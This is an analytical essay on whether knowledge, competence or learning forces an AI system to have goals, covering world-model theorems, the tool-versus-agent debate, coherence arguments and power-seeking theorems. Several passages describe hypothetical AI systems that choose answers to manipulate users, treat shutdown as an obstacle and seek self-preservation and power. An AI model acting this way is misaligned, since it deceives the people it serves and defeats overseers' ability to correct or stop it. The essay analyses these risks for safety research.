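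This is a very weak sense of "model". If a shut valve gives the same outcome whatever the system does, then a valve that has rusted shut is an optimal regulator, and it counts as a model because it assigns the same response to every state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator can observe the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer. The theorem also measures success by how predictable the outcome is. One of Conant and Ashby's examples of regulation is a hunter shooting at a pheasant, but by this measure a hunter who misses every time succeeds perfectly. They also grant that some optimal regulators are not models, though they regard these as needlessly complex.

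Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the definition covers systems that use no internal model, so the theorem is no evidence that such models are necessary. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), the theorem also depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

Wentworth found conditions under which a regulator does need a model. For example, a doctor might examine a patient in the morning, keep some notes, and learn only in the afternoon which of many possible decisions is needed. The notes should be as short as possible while still allowing the best choice for any of those decisions. If the possible decisions are varied enough that any difference in the patient's likely condition could matter to at least one of them, the notes have to record exactly how probable each condition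 is given the examination, and that information is a world model in the ordinary sense.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The observer need not use this interpretation, and a simpler one may be more useful. Both results, like the original, begin with a system that already regulates well.

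### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Two theorems from Google DeepMind do not rely on the weak definition of a model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes in known ways. One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the new patients, so the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms to judge the patients' risk correctly. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks of the kind they study, an agent that decides optimally under every such change must have learned the true causal model. They measure an imperfect agent by its regret, the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. When regret is small, the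 errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to it.

The theorem requires competence under changes to every variable in the environment, which is demanding. It also covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classifying with as little prediction error as possible. A program that kept classifying scans correctly through every such change would therefore count as an agent under the theorem, even if it only reported its predictions. So the theorem can't show that only a system with aims in the world would have a causal model.

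In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents whose actions change their environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action and stays fixed over time. The agent has at least two actions, sees the full state and never acts at random. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is its number of steps. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The failure rate δ is 0 for a perfect agent and 1 for one that may always fail.

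The recovery procedure gives the agent an either-or goal and watches its first move. Suppose we want to find out how likely action a is to lead to G, and that the agent can always return to the starting point and try again. We offer it this choice:

- begin with a, and then get G at most k times in ten tries of action a;
- begin with b, and then get G more than k times in ten tries of action a.

The agent's first action shows only which option it is pursuing. If the true probability is 0.9 and k is 8, the second option requires at least nine successes in ten tries. It succeeds with probability 0.74 and the first option with probability 0.26, so a perfect agent begins with b. If k is 9, the second option requires ten successes and its probability falls to 0.35, so the agent begins with a. The switch at 9 out of 10 indicates a probability of about 0.9. The printed algorithm first subtracts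 a half from the switching point, which gives 0.85 here and matters less with more tries. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole world model, although the agent never reports a probability.

Richens and colleagues print the bound on the error as

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate. Ten tries require a depth of 21, so for a perfect agent and P = 0.9 the error is at most 0.095. A hundred tries require a depth of 201, and the limit falls to 0.03. For an agent that is guaranteed only half the best possible success rate, it is still just 0.042. An agent that often fails must therefore have a good model if it can pursue very long goals at all.

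The result is very different for agents whose goals concern only the next step. If such an agent takes action a when told to reach G immediately, we learn at most that b wouldn't have been better. Both actions might lead to G with probability 0.9, or both with probability 0.01, and taking a would be optimal either way. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent with only immediate goals, even an optimal one, put no limits on any of these probabilities. Such an agent could know which action is best without knowing how likely any outcome is.

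They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 randomly chosen steps, then recovered a model from each agent's choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. But they had built these agents with an explicit world model inside, so the test shows that the procedure can find a model, not whether agents built without one would develop it.

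*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to some environments that the agent can't fully observe. It also shows that recovery can fail when every state looks the same to the agent. The best way to act may then not depend on the probabilities, so nobody can work them out from what the agent does.

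### The missing converse

All these results involve a world model, a goal and a policy, which is the system's way of choosing actions. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from a model and a policy. Their own procedure derives the model from a goal and a policy.

A proof that knowledge leads to strategy would have to derive a goal or a policy from the model alone. Richens and Everitt prove that anyone with an accurate causal model can find the best policy "for any given U", but the utility U is an input to that result, and a different U gives a different policy. The two-action table refutes the simplest converse, since the same table fits an agent that always takes a, an agent that always takes b, and a forecaster that takes neither.

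Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but they state that their theorem doesn't prove the agent uses this information to plan.

Knowledge might still lead to goals in some other way. According to coherence arguments, for example, a sufficiently competent system must act as if it had a goal. A learner might also need goals to collect its evidence. The theorems about world models don't prove either claim, so each needs its own argument.

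### How little has to be added

A less comforting implication of the same results is that, if a model and a goal are enough to determine a policy, anyone who has the model needs only a goal and some computing time to find one. Richens and colleagues write that an accurate world model can be used to find good policies for any well-defined objective without collecting more data. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) describes how to do this when real trials are expensive. Developers train a policy on simulated runs inside the model and score each run with a reward function. The paper adds that one model could serve many tasks, since they all take place in the same world.

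When there are only a few possible actions, the program that turns a world model into a planner is simple. It uses the model to predict how likely each outcome of an action is, weights the value of each outcome by its probability, and picks the action with the highest total. A student could write this program in an afternoon, even if the model took years and a lot of money to build.

With many possible actions, though, a short program can take impossibly long to run. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of turns will do to it, so the world model is perfect. Yet it took about thirty years of research to establish that every position can be solved in at most twenty moves. Even with a perfect model of the physical world, searching for the right actions there would be far harder than it is for the cube.

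### The tool AI debate

In 2012 people working on AI risk argued over whether an advanced AI would need the added step. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example was Google Maps, which is much better than a person at planning routes but only displays them for the driver to use or ignore. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern traces the idea to a conversation Karnofsky had with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn in 2011.

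*Tools versus agents* reproduces definitions of a tool and an agent in which both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity P. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and the main alternatives, while the agent carries out the action.

Karnofsky's tool searches for the action that scores best on P, so it is a planner that stops before acting rather than a predictor. It has fewer ways to act than an agent does, but it may be just as goal-directed.

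Yudkowsky replied that the part about summarising for the user hides much of the difficulty. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence because the resulting protein would cure cancer, no human could check the claim by looking at the sequence. The designers would want the tool to explain itself well. The natural way to program that is with a second planner, which predicts how each possible explanation would change the user's beliefs and selects the one with the best predicted effect.

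I think this is the strongest part of the reply.

Such a tool behaves strategically toward its reader, even if its only goal is to help the reader understand. A slightly different goal makes it dangerous. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient will certainly die soon, because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which removes the disease at no cost.

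This objection doesn't apply to a system that never chooses its words for their effect. A predictor could give plain probabilities, or explain things the way people usually do. Its explanations might be worse, and users might have to take more on trust.

Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally works by giving advice. A car's stability control brakes a wheel without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to approve them.

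Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted AI systems into four types in the book *Superintelligence*. An oracle answers questions, so a diplomat might ask it whether a ceasefire will hold. A genie carries out a command, such as negotiating a ceasefire, and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate, such as keeping the peace, and pursues it without further orders. A tool is software not designed to pursue goals. Genies and sovereigns have to plan. The term "oracle" covers both pure predictors and planners that select their answers for their effects.

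Bostrom doubted that calling something a tool makes it safe. If the software searches a very large space of solutions, it may find one that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. A sophisticated search may also have to plan its own work, such as how to get more computing power, and then it begins to look like an agent.

### Dangerous answers and strategic answerers

Even an oracle with no aims can produce a dangerous plan if somebody asks it "which plan would achieve X?" Suppose the diplomat asks which plan is most likely to make the ceasefire hold until March. Among a million candidates, the best humane plan has a 90% chance of success. Another plan, which starves the region until neither army can fight, has a 97% chance, so a search for the highest probability returns it. The world model is accurate and the answer is correct, but the question left out nearly everything the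 diplomat cares about. *Tools versus agents* gives a more extreme example, in which a system asked to prevent human suffering offers a plan to cure all diseases and a plan to kill everyone.

The answer is dangerous, but the system that gave it need not be strategic about its reader. A non-strategic system would return the same plan even if the diplomat were certain to reject it or nobody were going to read it. A strategic system that favoured a collapse of the ceasefire might report a 97% chance of success for a plan it expected to fail, but it would have no reason to do so if nobody would act on the report.

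The difference matters most when the user asks a second question. If the diplomat asks how many people would die under the plan, a non-strategic system gives its honest estimate, and the diplomat can reject the plan. A strategic system chooses that answer for its effect too, so further questions may only give it more chances to influence the diplomat. With a non-strategic system, the remaining danger is that users won't think of the right question or will act without asking one. This danger is considerable when a plan has ten thousand steps and nobody fully understands it.

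The diplomat's staff could also do the search themselves, with a loop that runs a million plans through a predictor, one at a time, and keeps the one with the highest probability of success. The loop and the predictor together form a planner, just as a forecaster does when combined with code that bets on its probabilities, and this planner can return the starvation plan just as easily. LawZero's Scientist AI design relies on a scaffold of this general kind to get useful work out of a predictor.

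### Agents that make poor use of a simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (January 2026) tested whether AI agents benefit from being given a world model. They used nine models that handle both images and text, from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. Four of the tasks required action: crossing a grid without falling through the ice, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Before each real move, the agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment, so it had access to a perfect model of the consequences.

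Most of them did slightly worse with it. Average success on the action tasks fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose for two:

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
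| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Reluctance to use the simulator can't fully explain the drop in performance, since Llama-4-Maverick used it almost every time and its performance fell the most. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting, average performance dropped further on every task. Agents that consulted the simulator more often also tended to fail more often, though hard problems may have caused both. The most common failures included looping and repeatedly replanning without making progress. Some scores improved, such as GPT-5's on the ice grid, which rose from 77% to 89%.

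The researchers also gave the models four sets of questions about pictures and let them use a video generator, Wan2.1, as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it, and average accuracy hardly changed for any model. The generator sometimes produced flawed images, so this half of the study is weaker evidence about how well the models use an accurate simulator.

The study shows that a system can have a goal and access to an accurate world model and still fail to combine them. An ordinary search program could use the same exact copy of the environment to test routes across a small grid, so the models lacked a sound procedure for deciding what to simulate and how to use the result. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025. Developers can train this skill directly, and Qian and colleagues propose using reinforcement learning to reward useful simulations. This would make the models better planners without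 expanding what the simulator can predict.

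## Whether high competence forces a system to have goals

None of the theorems about world models derives a goal from knowledge. Another well-known argument tries to derive one from competence:

1. A very capable system does not make choices that defeat its own preferences.
2. A system that never makes such choices acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.
3. Under most utility functions, staying switched on and gaining power are useful.
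4. A very capable system will therefore try to stay switched on and gain power.

A system that did this would be choosing its outputs for their effects. If the argument worked, nobody could build a highly competent system that wasn't strategic, however carefully they trained it.

### Money pumps and expected utility

Yudkowsky (2019), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, uses a pizza example to motivate the first two steps. Suppose someone prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with a slice of mushroom, they pay a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. They now have what they started with, minus a penny, and someone could repeat these trades indefinitely. Philosophers call this a money pump. A very capable system would presumably notice the pattern and stop.

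In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences fit a utility function. They considered lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They proved that one can represent a chooser as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the chooser either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
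- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z, and the same holds for any other odds.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

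Suppose a diplomat prefers peace to a truce and a truce to war. We can give peace a utility of 1 and war a utility of 0. The four conditions guarantee that the diplomat finds some gamble between peace and war as good as the truce. If that gamble has a 70% chance of peace, the truce has a utility of 0.7. The diplomat will then give up the truce for a gamble with an 80% chance of peace, but not for one with a 60% chance. One number per outcome is enough to predict the diplomat's choice between any two of the infinitely many gambles.

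These numbers summarise preferences that the diplomat already has. The theorem provides no way to find preferences in a system that has none.

### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the second step is almost empty, because a utility function can depend on the whole course of events. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe that works for any system:

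U(h, a) = 1 if the system would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Here h is everything that has happened so far. Whatever the system actually does at each step scores 1, and any other action would score less. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises expected utility, and so does a program that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". The pizza eater has made no mistake either, if that exact series of swaps was what they wanted. Grace (2021) gives an everyday example in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A person who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not fallen for a money pump.

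A utility function of this kind gives the robot no reason to protect itself. Under Shah's function, a broken robot scores 1 for lying still, because that is what it does when broken. A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible, by contrast, would have a reason to avoid breaking down. Shah's function fits an honest forecaster equally well. The forecaster scores 1 for reporting a 30% chance that the ceasefire will hold, and 1 for reporting nothing after somebody switches it off.

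Shah argues that even a twitching robot could be intelligent, because it could contain a part that predicts the future very accurately, including the effects of possible interventions, without that part influencing its movements. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a machine. That would mean the reason to expect goals is what people choose to build, rather than intelligence itself. Shah also accepts that a system that explicitly represents a utility function and maximises it would usually be goal-directed.

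*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that this reasoning is technically sound but argues that it misses a connection between utility and goals. On this view, a system is goal-directed when a utility function gives a compact way to predict its behaviour. Assuming that a chess engine is trying to win predicts thousands of its moves, whereas the twitching robot's utility function has to list every twitch. This is a sensible way to recognise goals, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't guarantee that every capable system has a compact utility function, so each system has to be checked. A compact function might also be harmless. An honest forecaster is easy to predict by assuming that it maximises how well its probabilities fit the evidence, but that function doesn't depend on what happens after someone reads the forecast.

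Grace defends the original argument differently. She argues that coherence may make some behaviour more likely even if it rules none out, and that a system's coherence should be judged against the preferences it actually has inside. Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple has a conflict to resolve and will probably drive off eventually.

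Grace describes a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by giving up everything except evenings. The user now pays $6 for no more than the basic membership offered. Some utility function fits these choices, but if the assistant cares about the user's money and exercise and weighs them inconsistently, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to fix it, and a more consistent competitor may replace it. Grace expects the resulting system to resemble the original but waste less. For example, a buyer who treats a red ball as worth anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire.

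This is a good argument about systems that already have conflicting preferences. Grace grants that nobody knows how strong the pressure to resolve the conflicts is, and people have long resisted it, as the Allais paradox shows. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Together, these choices violate the Independence axiom. Grace also grants that the argument doesn't obviously apply to a system without preferences, although its makers' preferences may create a similar pressure. A forecaster's makers would want it to stop contradicting itself, but fixing the contradictions would improve its forecasts without giving it a preference about the ceasefire.

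### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenges the second step in another way. AI safety researchers often cite "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that a system is liable to follow a strategy worse by its own standards than another it could have followed, unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley examines the theorems usually cited and finds that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention such strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

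Thornley focuses on Completeness. Suppose a collector has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If the collector were indifferent, they would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it. If the collector still has no preference with the extra dollar, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent their preferences.

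A collector with such gaps can avoid a money pump by never taking anything they like less than something they have already turned down. Suppose someone offers the collector the egg plus a dollar, or else a later choice between the egg alone and the album. Without the rule, the collector might pass up the first offer, since the album is no worse, and then take the egg alone, since it is no worse than the album. That loses a dollar for nothing. With the rule, a collector who passed up the egg and the dollar would then take the album. Thornley proves that the rule never requires anyone to act against a preference, provided that their strict preferences are transitive, they know in advance what they will be offered, and they can predict their own later choices.

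A reply posted under the essay objects that Thornley would need a stronger case against Completeness and other ways of constructing such arguments. Another objection is that a collector who follows the rule and ends up with the album has behaved exactly like someone who preferred the album all along. So a utility function still fits the behaviour in that example, though the same collector might choose the egg tomorrow.

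Thornley's criticism matters less than Shah's to whether a system behaves strategically. The collector lacks a complete ranking but still has preferences and plans ahead to satisfy them. Gaps in a ranking could affect the third step, though. A system that doesn't rank being switched off against carrying on would have no reason to accept a small loss to stay on.

Thornley's survey also shows that coherent beliefs and coherent preferences are separate requirements. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the ceasefire will hold and a 50% chance that it will fail. Anyone who bets on these numbers would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it holds and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it fails. They would spend $1.10 and get back $1 whatever happened. Arguments of this kind, known as Dutch book arguments, are a reason to expect a very capable forecaster's probabilities to add up to 100%.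 Thornley notes that they do not constrain preferences. The forecaster could correct its probabilities to 55% and 45% and still favour neither result.

### The orthogonality thesis and convergent goals

The third step relies on two theses that Bostrom set out in *Superintelligence*. According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligent machine could have almost any final goal (one it pursues for its own sake), from curing diseases to counting blades of grass. The thesis counters the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be kind.

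Bostrom's orthogonality thesis covers almost any goal, but as stated it doesn't address whether a system could be equally intelligent with no goal. Anyone who thinks a superintelligent system could have no goal therefore needs a separate argument. One could try to extend the thesis by treating the absence of a goal as a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. Such a function meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and ranks no action above another.

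The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a wide range of final goals lead to the same intermediate goals. Bostrom lists these intermediate goals as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) recalls a conversation around 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible chess could benefit from turning everything it can reach into chess computers.

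Bostrom's thesis is explicitly about agents, and it depends on their final goals being about the future. Steve Omohundro's earlier paper *The Basic AI Drives* also assumes goals in its definition of AI. Shah quotes Omohundro's explanation that calling a system an artificial intelligence means "it has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Omohundro's reasoning may well be right about such systems, but it can't show that every highly competent system has goals.

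### Counting the goals that favour power

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of the convergence thesis mathematically. Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off, or stay on and later choose between three other final situations, and we randomly assign a different value to each of the four. Being switched off has the highest value in a quarter of cases. In the other three quarters, a robot that chooses perfectly stays on to reach the best alternative. With 99 alternatives, it would stay on in 99% of cases. Staying on is useful because it lets the robot reach more of the situations that a randomly chosen goal might favour, even though the robot doesn't value survival itself.

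The general theorems apply to environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent must know how the environment works and act optimally, and its rewards must depend on which states it visits. One action must also keep open at least as many options as another, meaning that the futures available after the first include a matching copy of those available after the second. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any reward function, the first action is at least as good as the second under at least half of the possible rearrangements of the function's values among the states. The results about avoiding shutdown mainly concern agents that care about the distant future almost as much as the present.

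Later in 2021 Turner showed that the general tendency towards power disappears if rewards are attached to complete records of everything the agent has observed and done, as in Shah's recipe. A robot that is switched off can reach fewer places, but its record can still contain as many different sequences of attempted actions as before, and a randomly chosen goal might favour any of them.

In 2024, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the convergence thesis. Gallow found that agents with randomly chosen desires lean towards preserving those desires and keeping more choices available, but found no such general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list. Gallow concluded that the results give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

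The larger difficulty is that nobody picks an AI system's goals at random. A theorem that counts possible goals doesn't show which goals training will produce, or whether a trained network works towards its reward at all. For this reason, Turner has since warned against treating the theorems as evidence about trained networks.

The counting method also gives no weight to systems that are indifferent between outcomes, because if we choose four values at random from a continuous range, the chance that all four are exactly equal is zero. But engineers build a forecaster by training a program to match data, not by drawing a utility function at random, and this training need not involve assigning a value to any outcome.

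### Drexler's translator

Drexler proposes a collection of limited services instead of a single agent. One service might translate documents and another might design circuits, while others develop new services.

Part of the case that competence does not require goals is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rationality are easy to meet. A system that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, since it has no chance to be inconsistent. So does a fixed predictive model, which takes an input and returns an output. Drexler's examples include programs that predict the next state of a system, the result of an action, or whether people would approve of an outcome. More knowledge and better reasoning can improve all these predictions without giving the program a wider goal.

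Machine translation is Drexler's main example. To translate anything a person might write, a system would need to know about human motives, sport, technical subjects and much else. By 2016 Google's researchers had trained one model with 278 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to translate between 12 pairs of languages. The model represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever language they came from. More knowledge would improve the translations, but the task would still be to turn one piece of text into another, and it would end when the translation was finished. The system would only waste resources by acquiring more computers or guarding against being shut down tomorrow.

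Suppose such a system translates a ceasefire proposal and can predict that one sentence will enrage a general. A strategic translator would soften the sentence if it favoured peace or sharpen it if it favoured war. A translator confined to its task would use its knowledge of the general to make the translation exactly as insulting as the original. This requires an excellent understanding of how people react to words, but no preference about whether the general signs.

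Drexler adds that optimising a system for a narrow task can remove other abilities. A race car can't carry a load of passengers, because anything that would let it do so would slow it down. Likewise, if developers penalise wasted computation, a translator that spends time on plans unrelated to translation will score worse. This argument seems right where planning is wasted effort, but the penalty gives less protection if influencing the reader improves the score. In an example from Drexler's own report, Microsoft trained the chatbot XiaoIce partly to keep conversations going for as long as possible. XiaoIce and a translator could draw on the same knowledge of people, but only XiaoIce's score depends on what a person does next.

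The translation example shows that at least one task can use very broad knowledge while staying within fixed limits. Drexler calls it an open question how many other tasks are like this. Driving a car and designing a city's transport might be, but using the same understanding to maximise the profits of an autonomous company would be extremely risky. A collection of limited services could also be assembled into a powerful agent, and Drexler takes seriously the possibility that agent-like behaviour might emerge from one unintentionally. Even without such behaviour, useful software tends to survive, and software that earns resources tends to attract more of them. Drexler compares this to a plant growing towards light, which requires no plan.

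When Drexler reviewed the report in 2023, he acknowledged that language models had changed the situation. They had learned a great deal about the world from text, without striving or acting to get that knowledge, which supported the claim that a system can have knowledge without having goals. But Drexler had expected a specialised system for each service, and a single model could now translate, write code and give medical answers. It could also become an agent by playing the part of one. Depending on the prompt, the same model might pursue a limited task or propose a plan for conquering the world. Drexler called this far from reassuring, and concluded that general agents might be easier to build than the report had suggested.

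### Persistence and long tasks

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues, without using any theorem about utility, that competence brings goals. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (Soares, 2023) considers tasks such as large, novel engineering projects, in which unexpected problems keep appearing. To finish such a task, a system has to notice each problem, find a way round it and return to the same target. If every setback sent it towards a different target, it would rarely reach the original one.

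Soares says a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This sense of wanting implies nothing about the system's feelings or inner workings. People don't say a blender wants to blend apples, but they might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

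Persistence can make a system much more likely to finish a long project. If a project has 50 steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, a system that stops at the first failure finishes 36% of the time. A system that detects a failed step and retries it once, with the same chance of success, finishes 98% of the time.

Shah's twitching robot is not a counterexample, because it doesn't reliably bring about anything beyond its own twitching. Soares also argues that a system may end up with a different target from the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected people for having surviving descendants, but people came to want good food and admiring friends, and they later invented birth control. A system that is very good at getting round obstacles might then treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

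When Soares wrote this, AI systems were poor at long tasks and showed little sign of wanting anything, and Soares regarded these as almost the same fact. Developers have since built agents that often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. These agents want to finish their projects, in Soares's sense of "want". Whether they also resist correction depends on more than persistence and has to be measured. A later review of the essay points out that a system might want to finish a project and also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to put integrity first when the two conflict. Its persistence might also be built so that it doesn't extend to deceiving the people in charge.

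The same review also mentions the option of keeping people in the loop and using AI systems only to answer questions. Suppose the ceasefire breaks down in January. A planner whose goal is peace looks for another way to achieve it, while a forecaster lowers its probability that the ceasefire will hold until March. Both have responded competently to the same surprise, but only the planner has kept a target fixed and changed its actions to reach it. The forecaster doesn't need to overcome the obstacle, since a forecast of failure can be as accurate as a forecast of success. Soares's argument therefore doesn't apply to a system whose only task is to predict what will happen.

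If a diplomat kept asking the forecaster what to try next and carried out each answer, the two together would still form an agent that persists in the way Soares describes. But the goal would be the diplomat's, and the persistence would end when the diplomat stopped asking.

Hard questions are a more difficult case, because finding a proof of a theorem or a design for a rocket engine may take thousands of steps, and many of the first attempts will fail. The system has to keep returning to the problem and trying something else, which looks a lot like the persistence Soares describes. But the obstacles are failed lemmas and simulated nozzles that overheat, and the system can overcome them all within its own calculations. Like the chess engine, it is strategic only about the problem in front of it. Its strategy would be harder to confine to that problem if a calculation ran short of computing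 power, or if the answer depended on facts that nobody had yet collected.

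## Whether gaining knowledge requires acting

Even if a system can hold knowledge without goals, it may not be able to acquire the best knowledge without them. To learn as much as possible, it might have to choose which data to collect, intervene in the world to find out what causes what, and decide what to think about next. A learner can do some of these without the others. For example, a historian chooses which archives to read but can't rerun the past, and a mathematician decides what to think about without collecting any data.

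### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern argued in 2016 that AI systems that act will beat systems that only predict, because customers will prefer them and because acting will make them more intelligent.

The commercial half of the argument is that people usually want predictions only as a means to results, just as someone who asks for directions wants to reach a place. Keeping a person in charge of each action also slows a system down. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program needs for each decision, even infinitely fast software would only double the program's speed, so a competitor that removes the supervisor gains a large advantage. Gwern also cites YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The researcher who led the work called it YouTube's largest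 single launch improvement in two years, and said it could lead users "toward a different state".

YouTube replaced a predictor with a system that is strategic about its viewers. Gwern doubts that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is one. Google presumably tests changes on its users and keeps those that increase use, so the company and the app together pursue traffic and advertising revenue. But companies would have these reasons to build agents even if a predictor knew just as much, so the commercial part of Gwern's argument doesn't show that predictors must know less.

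Gwern's argument about intelligence is that an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so it can match the tool when other actions are useless and do better when they help. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and has to look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile.

This shows that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool. It does not show how big the difference is, or whether an agent that could answer like a tool would do so when its goal favoured another answer. The argument therefore depends on examples in which acting helps a lot.

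In active learning, a program chooses the examples it learns from. Suppose an archive holds a million letters filed by date, and at some point the writers switched to a new alphabet. A program that opens letters at random has to open about a thousand to locate the switch to within a thousandth of the archive. If it instead opens the middle letter and keeps halving the part that contains the switch, it needs only ten, because 2^10 is 1,024. In general, for an allowed error of ε, the number of examples needed falls from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε). Gwern takes this result from a 2010 survey and notes that it concerns a toy problem. For some ordinary statistical designs, Gwern cites gains of 50% or more.

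Data that people happen to produce also have gaps. Go programs trained only on human games can respond badly to some very crude strategies, because competent players never use them, so the records don't show how to answer them. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and then played against itself. Self-play raised it from professional to superhuman level and let it explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

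AlphaGo is good evidence that something has to act to produce the best data, but weaker evidence that the learner has to be the one acting. Once the games exist, a separate program that never plays a move can learn from the records to predict who wins from each position. AlphaGo itself contained a network trained this way. Similarly, an archivist could do the halving and give the learner the ten results.

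### Whether choosing a calculation is strategic

Gwern also counts many choices made inside the computer as actions. A network can give more weight to some parts of its input, spend more steps on hard questions, or pick the examples it trains on next, and another program can choose the network's size and layout. All of these choices can make a predictor more accurate, so if they are all strategic, a very good predictor can hardly avoid behaving strategically.

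A translation network that gives extra weight to a sentence's subject when it produces the verb is only computing a function of its input, without predicting any effects. The program that searches the archive does select an action for its predicted effect, because it opens the middle letter to narrow the range of possible dates. It is strategic about its own uncertainty, much as a chess engine is strategic about the board, but its rule has no place for a preference about anything else, such as who reads the letters next.

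A network trained only to reduce its errors would spend as long as possible on every question, so developers penalize it for each step of computation. Gwern points out that the right penalty depends on what hardware costs and how much people value the results, so setting it brings slightly more of the world into the training objective. A larger penalty makes a forecaster stop working on the ceasefire question sooner, but gives it no reason to favour war or peace.

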